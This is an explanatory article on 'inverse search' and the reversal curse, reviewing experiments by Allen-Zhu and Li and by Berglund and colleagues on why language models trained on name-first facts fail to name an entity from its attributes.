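# Inverse search: how well language models name an entity from its attributes

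## What inverse search is, and how it relates to the reversal curse

Inverse search is the task of naming an entity from its attributes when the text a language model learned from gave the entity first. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people so that they could control exactly what the training text contained. One biography opens with the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The question "When was Anya born?" follows the order of that sentence, since the model is given the name and has to produce the date. Answering "Who was born on October 2, 1996?" requires inverse search, because the model has to produce the name from the date. In the first experiments on the subject, models that could answer the first kind of question got almost none of the second kind right.

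Answering the first question is forward retrieval, which means stating an attribute of a named entity, with the name and attribute in the same order as in the training text. Answering the second is inverse search. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so forward retrieval depends on P(attributes | name), the probability of the attributes given the name, and inverse search depends on P(name | attributes). The condition should also include the relation, since October 2, 1996 could be somebody's wedding day. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, therefore write a fact as a triple of source, relation and target (here Anya, "born on" and the date), and express the reverse question as P(source | relation, target).

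Whether a search counts as inverse depends on the order in which the training text gives the entity and its attributes, not on how the question is worded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call the entity that comes first in the source passage the subject and the later one the object. A question is "direct" if its answer is the object and "reverse" if its answer is the subject. If Anya's biography had begun "The person born on October 2, 1996 is Anya Briar Forger", the question "Who was born on October 2, 1996?" would have been a forward one. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li also train models on biographies that put the name last, and they no longer count the task as inverse search there.

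In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ask models such as GPT-4 about real celebrities, for example who Tom Cruise's mother is and who her son is. They call their conclusions from these questions somewhat tentative because outsiders cannot check the order in which a released model's training text stated the facts.

### Why word order matters in training

Most large language models, including the GPT and Llama families, learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training goes through a text from left to right and, at each token, adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) so that this token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, write out what this amounts to for a sequence x of D tokens:

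log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

Suppose for simplicity that Anya's name is one token and her birth date another. The sentence about her then trains P(name) and P(date | name). It does not train P(name | date), because the model predicts the name before it sees the date.

On paper this omission should do no harm. The rules of probability allow the same pair to be split up in either order:

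P(name) × P(date | name) = P(date) × P(name | date)

So anyone who knows the left-hand side for every name can calculate P(name | date). A sequence of D tokens can be factorized in D! orders, all of which describe the same joint distribution. But a neural network computes each prediction from its prompt rather than from a stored joint distribution, and the left-to-right objective doesn't require its predictions in one direction to agree with those in the other. Kitouni and colleagues call a mismatch between orderings the "factorization curse", and count the difficulty with inverse search as one instance of it.

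Their example is a list of soccer players in which each name comes before the player's statistics. A model could memorise the list perfectly without any direct training on finding the player who fits a given position and nationality. A database can do this routinely because it can look up a record by any of its fields.

One indirect way to use the equation above is to measure how probable the model finds "October 2, 1996" after each candidate name and keep the name that scores best. Seo and Lim (2026) do this with parents and children in *Distilling Directional Verification*, measuring how probable the parent's name is after each candidate child. They point out that if the two directional probabilities and the prior probability of each name came from a single joint distribution, scoring in either direction would rank the candidates identically, once the scores correct for how common each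 name is. However, the method needs a list of candidates, which an ordinary question about Anya's birthday doesn't provide.

All of this concerns in-weights facts, which a model learned in training and must recall from its parameters. An in-context fact is one written in the prompt. If a user pastes Anya's biography above the question "Who was born on October 2, 1996?", the model can find the name in the prompt, and the order of the words in the biography matters much less. Berglund and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their claim. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* and apply it to step-by-step reasoning. In their view, such reasoning helps a model work with evidence it already has but does not guarantee that the model will retrieve that evidence from its parameters.

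A failed inverse search is informative only if the fact is in the model's weights, so researchers check that separately. Allen-Zhu and Li check by asking the forward question. Calderon and colleagues, who work with models whose training data they cannot see, give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and test whether it can supply the rest. They say that a model that passes "encodes" the fact, and that it "knows" the fact only if it also answers two direct and two reverse questions about it. By this definition, a model that can state Anya's birthday but cannot name her when given the date encodes the fact without knowing it. Allen-Zhu and Li describe much the same condition as knowledge that the model stores but cannot manipulate.

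### Scoring an answer

Inverse search can test recall, where the model produces the name without being given options, or recognition, where it picks the name from several options. For instance, each multiple-choice question from Calderon and colleagues has the right answer and three wrong ones of the same type and theme.

The usual measure of recall is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the output is the expected string. This measure is strict, and Berglund and colleagues note that names are easier to match exactly than descriptions, which a model can word in many ways. Forward and inverse scores from the same experiment therefore do not measure quite the same thing, and the difference favours inverse search, where the answer is a name.

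Any score needs to be compared with chance, the score a model would get by guessing. On a question with four options, chance is 25%. For recall, it depends on how many answers the guesser has to choose from. Berglund and colleagues put 30 invented celebrities in each part of their data, so a model that names one of the 30 at random would be right 3.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li draw first names from a pool of 400, so a guessed first name is right about once in 400 tries. A guessed full name would be right about once in 100,000 tries, even if the guesser had the complete list of people in the basic version of the data.

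Exact match can also hide partial learning, because training might make the correct name ten times more probable and still leave another name more probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore add a second test, which compares the probability the model gives the correct name with the probability it gives a random name from the same data. This test could detect even a slight increase in the correct name's probability from training on the forward sentence.

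Some keys fit more than one person, so even a model that remembers everyone can score below 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li draw birth dates from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which gives 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, or about 1.5 people per date. If the grader accepts only the one person the question's writer had in mind, a model that remembers everyone and names one person per date would be right roughly 52% of the time (calculated from those figures, assuming every date is equally likely). Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that some of their questions lack a unique answer, but argue that a working inverse search should still reach some non-trivial accuracy. The calculation is consistent with their argument, since a 52% ceiling cannot explain a score near zero. Adding the birth city, one of 200, makes nearly every key unique. Seo and Lim have the same problem with parents who have several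 children, and they accept any true child as correct.

A model trained only on biographies may also fail, whatever the direction of the question, because it has not learned to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also train on questions and answers about half of the people, either alongside the biographies or afterwards, by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset). They then test on the other half, the held-out people. The model has trained on these people's biographies, but on no questions about them.

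### Two papers in September 2023

Two groups reported the failure within days of each other. Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, in the group around Lukas Berglund and Owain Evans, noticed it while working on an earlier paper about situational awareness in language models. The group then ran experiments on the failure and named it the "reversal curse". Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, at Meta, and Yuanzhi Li, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, were studying what a model can do with facts it has memorised. They tested four operations: retrieving a fact, classifying it ("Was Anya born in an even month?"), comparing two people, and inverse search. Their paper circulated inside Meta on September 18 and became public on September 25, after the reversal curse paper.

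Berglund and colleagues, who mostly used fine-tuning, write that Allen-Zhu and Li "found the same phenomenon" in models trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that a concurrent study observed similar results under the name "reversal curse". That name became the more common one, and by March 2024 Allen-Zhu had co-authored a paper with the term in its title, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). "Inverse search" is now used mainly as the name of the task.

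### Where the two ideas coincide and where they do not

Inverse search is the task of naming an entity from its attributes. The reversal curse is the claim that a model trained on "A is B" will not automatically generalise to "B is A". In the version that Berglund and colleagues formalise, the model gives the correct name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description. They offer two readings of why this matters. The first is that the model fails at logical deduction, since "B is A" follows from "A is B" by the symmetry of identity. They consider this a simplification, because a model trained to predict human text might have drawn the inference without showing it. The second is that the model fails to learn a pattern in its training data. Ordinary text often states the same fact in both orders, so a model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability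 of one order after seeing the other.

The claim doesn't require the answer to be a person's name. Berglund and colleagues also test the opposite arrangement, in which the training text puts the description before the name and the question gives the name. In another experiment, the training text contains instructions of the form "answer with this when you see that question", so the answer comes before the question. For translation, they cite 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues on which training examples most influence a model's output when it translates from English into Mandarin. The table lists some of these cases alongside Anya's.

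| Training text | Later question | Is it inverse search? | Does the reversal curse predict failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" | Who was born on October 2, 1996? | Yes | Yes |
| Anya's biography, in six sentences | Who studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms? | Yes | Only by extension, as no single sentence holds the whole key |
| "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" | Who is Uriah Hawthorne? | No, the question gives the name | Yes |
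| An instruction to answer "Charlotte's Web" on seeing a question about a favourite childhood book | The question about the book | No | Yes |
| "The person born on October 2, 1996 is Anya Briar Forger" | Who was born on October 2, 1996? | No, the text gave the date first | No |

Inverse search and the reversal curse coincide fully in the first row, where the training text puts the name first, one description identifies the person, and the model must recall the name. The main experiment by Berglund and colleagues fits this case because they meant each invented description to fit exactly one person.

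Inverse search goes further in the second row. Allen-Zhu and Li ask for people by birth date alone, by date and city, and by longer combinations up to the whole biography. A longer key gives the model more information and makes the answer unique, but the model must also combine attributes from separate sentences, so a failure could have a second cause besides direction. Berglund and colleagues do not test such keys, and they list relations among several entities as future work.

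In the third row, "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" asks for an attribute of a named person, just as a question about Anya's birthday does. It is still a reversed question, because the training text put the description before the name. Anyone who sorts test questions by form alone would classify it as forward retrieval and misread the score.

The curse also has a looser definition than the one its discoverers formalised. Ang Lv and colleagues, in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), found the concept "somewhat ambiguously defined" and proposed a general version, in which a model handles statements of the form aRb well, where R is a relation, but has difficulties or makes errors with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. Having "difficulties" is a much weaker condition than doing no better than a random name. A model that names the right person from a birthday a third of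 the time, and states the person's birthday nearly always, has the curse under the looser definition but not the original one.

The general version does correct the slogan's suggestion that reversing a fact means swapping the words around "is". Jeon and colleagues warn that the "A is B" shorthand can mislead. The inverse of "Anya was born on October 2, 1996" is "October 2, 1996 is the birth date of Anya", a different relation with the same content. Some sentences do not imply their swapped version. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of "Alice likes Bob", which does not imply that Bob likes Alice, and they test whether models swap the names anyway. A model that always swapped the names would do well on many reversal tests for the wrong reason.

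## Training models from scratch on invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. They picked the attributes at random, except for the employer's city, which depends on the employer, so everyone who works for Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park. Each biography starts with the person's name and has six sentences, one for each attribute, with wording that varies from person to person. In Anya's biography, for example, her name is followed by her birth date, then "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", then sentences about her studies and her job.

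Real names often reflect where and when people were born, so a model could score some points on real people by guessing a plausible name. The invented people's attributes are assigned at random, so a birth date gives no clue to the name. A model can reliably name the right person only if it has learned which name goes with which birth date.

For the main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 12-layer GPT-2, the size of the smallest version OpenAI released in 2019, from random weights. Training took 80,000 steps with 96 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 3.9 billion tokens in total. If a biography takes up roughly 80 tokens, the model went through the facts about each person nearly 500 times, always with the name before the facts.

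### Questions about half of the people

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on inverse-search questions and answers about 50,000 of the people. A model's score is its accuracy on questions about the other 50,000, the held-out people.

There are ten types of question. Each one gives the model some attributes and asks for either the first name or the full name of the person. The attributes come in five combinations:

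- the birth date
- the birth date and the birth city
- the major, the university and the employer
- the major, the university, the employer and the birth city
- all six attributes

The easiest type of question gives all six attributes in the biography and asks only for the first name, which is one of 400.

In some experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on the biographies alone and then fine-tuned them on questions with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. They chose LoRA because it had given better results than ordinary fine-tuning on forward questions. In other experiments, they mixed questions into the biographies from the start, with questions making up either half or 80% of the mixture.

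They ran each approach with two different settings and kept the better score. This makes the negative result more convincing because it favors the models, though it would weaken a claim of success.

### Rewriting the biographies

A failed inverse search means little if the model cannot answer forward questions either, which happens easily. In a companion paper on how models store and extract knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can memorise a set of biographies and still get 0% on forward questions about them, whatever fine-tuning follows. They traced this to where the model encodes the facts. A model trained on a single fixed biography of Anya may produce "Princeton" from the words before it, without connecting Princeton to her name.

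Their remedy is to write about each person in more than one way. They used three kinds of rewriting, alone and in combination:

- several biographies per person, up to five, each with different wording
- biographies with the six sentences in random order
- biographies that repeat the full name where the original has a pronoun

There are 16 datasets, including the basic version. The most heavily rewritten one has five biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence.

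In that last dataset, every sentence starts with "Anya Briar Forger", so from the second sentence onwards her name comes after some of her attributes. Training still puts little pressure on the model to connect the date with the name, because the model can predict the name by copying it from a few words earlier in the same biography. This is presumably why Allen-Zhu and Li refer to the first appearance of the name when they describe what would count as reversed data.

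### Forward accuracy against inverse accuracy

Accuracy on inverse search for the held-out people was near zero with all 16 datasets and both training methods, even on the easiest question type. The table compares this with forward accuracy for three combinations of dataset and training method. The forward figures come from models that trained on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, then answered such questions about the other half.

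| Biographies | When the model trains on questions | Forward accuracy | Inverse-search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | After the biographies | 9.7% | Near zero |
| One per person | Together with the biographies | Over 85% | Near zero |
| Five per person, sentences shuffled | After the biographies | Over 96.6% | Near zero |

The first row is weak evidence about direction because that model could hardly answer forward questions either. The other two rows are much more informative. In the third, the model could state nearly everything about a held-out person when given the name, but could almost never name the person when given everything else.

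In their conference slides, Allen-Zhu and Li describe a version of the experiment that gives the model even more help. The model first trains on forward questions about all 100,000 people, then on inverse questions about half of them. Its accuracy on inverse questions about the other half is 0%, even with all six attributes given. Practice at stating a person's birth date does not help the model find the person, which makes sense, since a forward question also puts the name before the date.

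Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with a Llama model of the same size and then with larger GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, using models up to about 5.5 times the size of the original and datasets of up to 5 million people. They describe the results as almost identical. The GPT-2 models treat a year such as 1996 as a single token, while the Llama and Mistral models split it into four, so how a model splits dates into tokens does not appear to matter.

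### What a perfect memory would score

Because some people share a birth date, even a model that remembers everyone could give the right full name from the date alone only about 52% of the time. The chance that a given one of the 67,200 possible dates belongs to none of the 100,000 people is (1 − 1/67,200)^100,000, or about 22.6%. The other 77.4% of the dates, about 52,000, belong to at least one person, and the model can be right about one person for each date.

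The score covers only the held-out people, which could lower the ceiling because a model might favor names it has already produced in answering its training questions. In the worst case, it would name a held-out person only if nobody from the training questions had the same birthday. About 47.5% of the held-out people meet that condition. Some of them share a birthday with another held-out person, which lowers the ceiling to about 34%, still far above zero.

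Adding the birth city gives 13.44 million combinations. Only about 370 pairs of people would share one, so the accuracy ceiling rises to 99.6%. With all six attributes, it is practically 100%.

In the larger datasets, however, about 74 people share each birth date if Allen-Zhu and Li drew the 5 million people from the same lists of dates and cities.

| Attributes in the question | Ceiling with 100,000 people | Ceiling with 5 million people |
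|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 52% | 1.3% |
| Birth date and birth city | 99.6% | 84% |
| All six | Over 99.9% | Over 99% |

On that assumption, a near-zero score on the birth date alone means very little at 5 million people, because even a model that remembered everything perfectly would score close to zero. The evidence at that scale comes from questions that give longer combinations of attributes, which remain answerable but which models also fail.

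Guessing a first name gives a score of 0.25%. Neither shared attributes nor the length of full names can explain a score near 0.25% on the easiest question, because it requires only a first name and the highest possible score is close to 100%.

### Moving the name

The comparison so far doesn't show whether the models fail because of the order of the text or because finding people by their attributes is simply harder. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li made four more datasets that keep the same facts but change where the name appears. Each has five biographies per person.

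In the first dataset, the biography opens with "The person was born on October 2, 1996", and the name first appears at the start of the second sentence. In the second dataset, the name appears in the third sentence. In the other two, it comes at the end, in the sentence "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". One of these two keeps the attributes in a fixed order, and the other shuffles them.

Accuracy on the held-out people improved only when the training data put some attributes before the first mention of the name. Because the people, facts and questions stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that the order of the text causes the failure. It also rules out the simpler explanations that the models are too small to store links from attributes to names or can't learn the question format.

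The position of the name in the training text determines which questions the text prepares a model to answer. The table gives the expected result for each dataset, based on its text rather than on measured scores.

| Where the name first appears | Attributes before it | Questions that use at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence (the standard biographies) | None | None |
| Second sentence | Birth date | Birth date; date and city; all six |
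| Third sentence | Birth date, birth city | Birth date; date and city; the four-attribute question; all six |
| End | All six, in a fixed order | All |
| End, with sentences shuffled | All six, in random order | All |

When the name is in the second sentence, the model trains on P(name | birth date). It should still fail to name a person from major, university and employer, because those attributes come after the name. Its accuracy when given all six attributes should improve only partly, because only the birth date comes before the name, and the birth date alone can identify at most about 52% of the people.

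Even when the name comes last, the biography trains the model to predict it from all six attributes, while a question may supply only one. A model could in principle learn to rely on the complete set and do badly with part of it. Shuffling the sentences should help a little, since the same attribute then won't always come directly before the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li include these datasets only as an illustration. Putting the name last has a drawback, because by the same logic a model trained only on such biographies should have trouble stating Anya's birth date when given her name.

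### Order also matters among the attributes

Two other results from the same project show that the effect is not limited to names. The questions in both include the person's name, so they count as forward retrieval.

In one test, the model has to give two attributes in a single answer. In some of the datasets, the employer always comes before the employer's city. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on these datasets answered "Which company and where did Anya Briar Forger work for?" with 98% accuracy, but "Where and which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" with only 5%. This is probably because the employer determines the city, so during training the model could always work out the city from the employer it had just predicted, and never had to get from the person to the city directly. Models trained on the datasets with shuffled sentences, where the city often comes before the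 employer, answered both versions almost perfectly.

Models that gave the full birth date with 100% accuracy were only about 20% accurate when asked for the birth year alone. Dates in the biographies have the form "October 2, 1996", so the models were trained to predict the year from the name, month and day together, not from the name alone.

In all these cases, the model answers well when the question gives it the same kind of context that came before the answer in training. Shuffling the sentences fixes the problem with employer and city because it varies which of them comes first. It doesn't help with inverse search because the name still comes at the start of the biography.

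### Why practice on half of the people does not transfer

Training questions about 50,000 people don't teach a model how to search, but they do teach it to name those people from their attributes. A question that lists Anya's attributes and has "Anya Briar Forger" as its answer puts the attributes before the name, so training on it directly raises P(name | attributes) for Anya. Allen-Zhu and Li note that accuracy on the people in the training questions could easily reach 100%.

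Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, another of their invented people, was born in September and majored in Music. Her biography trains the model to produce those attributes after her name. If she is one of the held-out people, the model is not trained on questions about her. The question about Anya teaches it that questions of this form call for a name, and which name goes with Anya's attributes, but contains nothing about Sabrina. If the biography did not create a link from Sabrina's attributes to her name, questions about other people cannot create it, however many there are.

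Allen-Zhu and Li's other tasks show that fine-tuning on part of the population can transfer to the rest. One task is to say whether a person was born in an even month. After fine-tuning on this question for 50,000 people, their GPT-2 model answered correctly for 95.3% of the held-out people, compared with 50% for guessing. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it reached 75.9%. In another task, each of the 100 majors has a number, and the model must give the number for a person's major. It reached 91.7% on the held-out people, compared with 1% for guessing.

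The difference is whether what a model learns from one person applies to others. Whether October is an even month is the same fact for everyone born in October, so a model can learn it from Anya and apply it to a stranger whose birth month it can retrieve. The numbers for the majors work the same way. But the link between October 2, 1996 and Anya applies only to her, so each new person needs a new link.

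A model could do inverse search without new links by going through the people it knows, retrieving each one's birth date in the forward direction, and stopping when the date matches. But the models here have to begin the name straight after the question, so they have only 12 layers of computation in which to consider up to 100,000 people. Fine-tuning would have to find a way to do this search in parallel, and the results suggest that it does not. In their slides, Allen-Zhu and Li call reversed fine-tuning data "useless", which is true for the held-out people. Teaching a model inverse search this way requires reversing every fact separately.

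### How far the claim reaches

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and their slides call this a "universal law". But they also state that this does not hold when the training data presents the knowledge in reverse, so the claim applies only to facts the model was trained on in only one order.

The evidence for that situation is strong. The models trained only on text written for the experiments, so they cannot have picked up the reversed facts elsewhere. The failure persists across 16 versions of the biographies, two ways of training on questions and three model families, and it disappears when the name's position in the biography changes.

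The experiments also bear on the suggestion by Berglund and colleagues that models fail to learn how often text states a fact in both orders. For 50,000 people, the training text gives the name before the attributes in the biographies and after them in the questions. Despite this many examples, the model did not apply the pattern to the other 50,000 people. However, the reversed version was always a question from a small set of templates. Ordinary text reverses facts in far more varied ways, and that variety might help a model to generalise.

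The word "period" goes further than the experiments in several respects, including model size. By a rough calculation from its dimensions, the largest model tested has about half a billion weights, while Llama-3.1-405B, a released model that Allen-Zhu and Li discuss elsewhere, has about 800 times as many. They argue that they did not need larger models because their data is clean and they trained for long enough. This is a good argument about storing facts, which the small models already do almost perfectly, but it is less convincing about whether a larger model would generalise differently. Still, accuracy was near zero at every size they tried, so there is no upward trend to project to larger models.

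The data is also much simpler than real text. It describes one kind of entity, in one kind of document, with attributes that have no connection to the names. This makes the experiment clean, but the results do not directly predict how a released model will do on real people. Real text includes lists of people born on a given day, as well as photo captions and award announcements that describe people before naming them. Facts that appear in such places fall under the exception. A model can also often narrow down a real name from a date and a place without having learned any particular link. The paper also reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real people and texts, but only as illustrations, since the researchers could not control what the models had trained on.

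All the models in these experiments learn by next-token prediction, and Allen-Zhu and Li blame the failure on this left-to-right training. Moving the name shows that text order matters under such training, but the inverse-search experiments do not compare it with other kinds of training. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that a model such as BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, would not solve the problem, but later researchers dispute this.

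The models also had to answer immediately, without writing down any intermediate steps. In the question about even months, Allen-Zhu and Li found that letting the model write down the month first raised accuracy on the held-out people from 75.9% to 94.2%, with 10,000 people in the training questions. The inverse-search questions have no such intermediate step, and it is not obvious what a model could usefully write down between a birth date and a name. However, Allen-Zhu and Li report one case in which GPT-4 finds an earlier passage of text by reasoning, using Bible verse numbers. The models' failure to answer immediately therefore does not rule out other methods that use intermediate steps.

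ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the work in 2025 as an extended abstract without the technical details, although Allen-Zhu and Li write there that the full paper went through the conference's review. The abstract repeats the broad version of the claim, that models fail "regardless of training methods, data, or model size".

Finally, a score near zero doesn't rule out a slight gain in the probability of the right name. With 50,000 held-out people, guessing first names at random would give about 125 correct answers (0.25%), with a standard deviation of about 11. An accuracy of 0.4%, or 200 correct answers, would therefore suggest that the model had learned something in the reverse direction, though too little to be useful in practice. The paper's phrase "near-zero" covers both 0.25% and 0.4%.

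## Fine-tuning on invented facts, compared with putting the facts in the prompt

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments left open whether a large model pretrained on ordinary text would do better, and whether training on a name-first sentence makes the right name slightly more probable. Berglund and colleagues tested both by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 models on facts about invented celebrities.

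### Thirty invented celebrities

GPT-4 generated names with matching descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the pairs were divided at random into three groups of 30. In the name-first group, every training sentence puts the name before the description, and in the description-first group the order is reversed. The third group states each fact in both orders, though never in the same document, to help the models learn that facts come in both orders.

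Each fact appears in 30 paraphrases per order, for 3,600 short documents in total. The paraphrases change the wording but keep the order. In a comment on the forum post announcing the paper, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one of its authors wrote that paraphrasing "makes a big difference" when trying to put a fact into a model, but that they did not understand why. Allen-Zhu and Li also needed varied wording before their models could answer forward questions after fine-tuning.

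The test used ten new prompts for each fact. Some were questions, such as "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?", and others were sentences for the model to finish. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and for a later run that trained the smallest (350 million) on 40,000 documents.

| Model and data | Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
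|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B, 30 facts per group | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3-175B, 30 facts per group | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3-350M, 100 facts per group | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3-350M, 100 facts per group | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Only the reverse scores in the name-first rows measure inverse search. In the first row, the model gave the right description for half of the prompts that named a celebrity, but never gave the right name for a description. The 50.0% probably understates what it had learned, since exact match is a stricter test for descriptions than for names. This problem is worse in the third row, where 100 paraphrases per fact gave the model many more ways to word a description.

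### Whether the right name became any likelier

A model that scores 0.0% could still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they gave the model the description in ten prompts and averaged the log-probability of the correct name, then did the same for a wrong name picked at random. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more likely name. A value of −10.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 36,000.

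They fine-tuned each size of GPT-3 three times. The table averages the three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct name | Random wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 |

In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the wrong one, though the difference was not significant in any single run under either of two statistical tests. The wrong names were chosen at random, which may explain the difference. Some could belong to people whose training sentences put the description first, and training would have made those names more likely after any description.

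With only 30 names, a single run isn't very sensitive. Based on the reported p-values, the probability of the correct name would have had to rise roughly threefold for a run to show a significant gain. A correct answer would need a much larger rise, since a name at 1 in 36,000 has to become thousands of times more probable before the model will output it. Nearly all the runs differ in the opposite direction, so there is no sign of a consistent gain that the tests were too weak to detect.

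### Attempts to help the models

Berglund and colleagues were trying to establish a negative result, and they acknowledge that there could always be a setup in which models do generalize. They therefore tried several changes that might have helped:

- **Model size.** The four sizes of GPT-3 differ by a factor of 500, and the gap between correct and random names did not change in the models' favor.
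- **Training settings.** They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size with GPT-3-350M and 12 with Llama-7b. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all of them.
- **Paraphrases.** These helped the models answer new prompts in the trained order but not in reverse.
- **Facts in both orders.** The third group of celebrities gave the models 30 examples of people described both ways, and the models did not extend the pattern to the others.
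- **More data.** The run with 40,000 documents had 100 people in each group instead of 30, and reverse accuracy was 0.0%.
- **Prompt tuning.** This method freezes the model's weights and trains only a short series of vectors that the model processes before the user's text.

The prompt-tuning test used Llama-7b and 30 variations of the sentence about Daphne Barrington. Berglund and colleagues measured how well the model predicted her name after her own description and after unrelated descriptions. It did equally well in both cases, so her description was not helping. This test covers only one fact, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

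The 30 people in the third group are also a small sample for learning a general pattern. A second fine-tuning experiment gave the models many more examples.

### Instructions that put the answer first

In Experiment 3, the training text contains instructions for answering questions, written as "Answer [question] with [answer]" in one dataset and "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" in the other. Each dataset has 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training text also includes the question followed by its answer. The test consists of the remaining 100 questions.

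Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute even those few correct answers to chance, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions. For instance, a model asked for a favorite childhood book will occasionally be right if it responds with some book title from its training data.

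In the answer-first dataset, training on 1,000 pairs in both orders did not help the models with the other 100, which appeared in only one order. That is many more examples than in Experiment 1, although the models were learning to follow instructions rather than to name people.

### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues then gave GPT-3 models the same facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. In each prompt, they gave three worked examples of the task, stated one fact, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and then asked the question in the other direction.

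With the facts in the prompt, the three larger models reversed all of them correctly. The 350M model reversed every name-first fact and 29 of the 30 description-first facts (96.7%). The smallest model could therefore reverse facts in its prompt, while the model 500 times its size could not reverse facts learned through fine-tuning. These results rule out the explanation that the models fail after fine-tuning because they misinterpret the question or don't recognize that both sentences refer to the same director.

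This is an easy test of reversal, though, because the relevant fact appears directly above the question. A model could score well by copying the most recent name without checking whether the description fits. Later work at Google DeepMind used a harder test, with many people in the prompt so that the model had to find the right one, and got a similar result.

### Why visible text works in both directions

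A transformer, the type of network behind these models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the operation that lets the vector at one position collect information from earlier positions. It compares what the current position is looking for with what each earlier position contains, and copies mainly from those that match. If the prompt contains the sentence about Barrington and then the question "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?", the model can answer in roughly these steps:

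1. In the first sentence, the title comes after the name. The position of the title can therefore collect the information that it belongs with Daphne Barrington.
2. The title appears again in the question. Attention compares this second appearance with the earlier text and finds the first one, since the two are the same string.
3. The position in the question collects what the first appearance holds, including its link to the name.
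4. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce an answer, attention goes back to the name and copies it.

Real models spread this work over many layers and may do it in other ways. The same steps work with the roles exchanged if the sentence puts the description first and the question is about Barrington. The name in the question matches the name in the sentence, and the representation at that position already includes the description before it. Both strings are in the prompt, so the model can match either one and copy the other. The model needs no training on Daphne Barrington for this, because matching and copying work for any string.

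After fine-tuning, the model answers without the sentence in its prompt, so its weights have to turn the title into the name. Training on the name-first sentence made the description a more likely output when the input is "Daphne Barrington". It did not train the model to recognize the description and produce the name, which the reverse question requires.

As with Anya's biography, the model predicts the name before it sees the rest, so training can make "Daphne Barrington" more likely as the opening of a document but not as the answer to a question about the title. A commenter on the forum post compared this to a lookup table, in which the entry from A to B is separate from the entry from B to A. Berglund and colleagues similarly suggest that the weight update is "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training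 Dynamics* (2024) reports that transformers trained on small artificial datasets can also reverse facts in the prompt but not facts in the weights.

A model learns to match and copy during training. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on made-up relations between 1,000 entities. Each relation, such as "X contains Y", has an inverse. The training text included 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them, and 12.5% of the training sequences stated a relation in both directions within one document.

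The model recalled the forward facts and could reverse a relation in its prompt, but its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero. This is a stronger test of whether models can learn to reverse facts from examples, because 99% of the facts appeared in both orders. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar result with facts about people, half of whom appeared in both orders.

Lampinen and colleagues also added the relevant training document to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, both during training and at test time. The model then answered the missing reversals very well. When they repeated this without the training documents that state a relation both ways, accuracy was only about 12%. Putting the fact in the prompt was not enough for a model that had never been trained to reverse facts stated there. GPT-3 had presumably had plenty of such training from ordinary text before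 Berglund and colleagues tested it.

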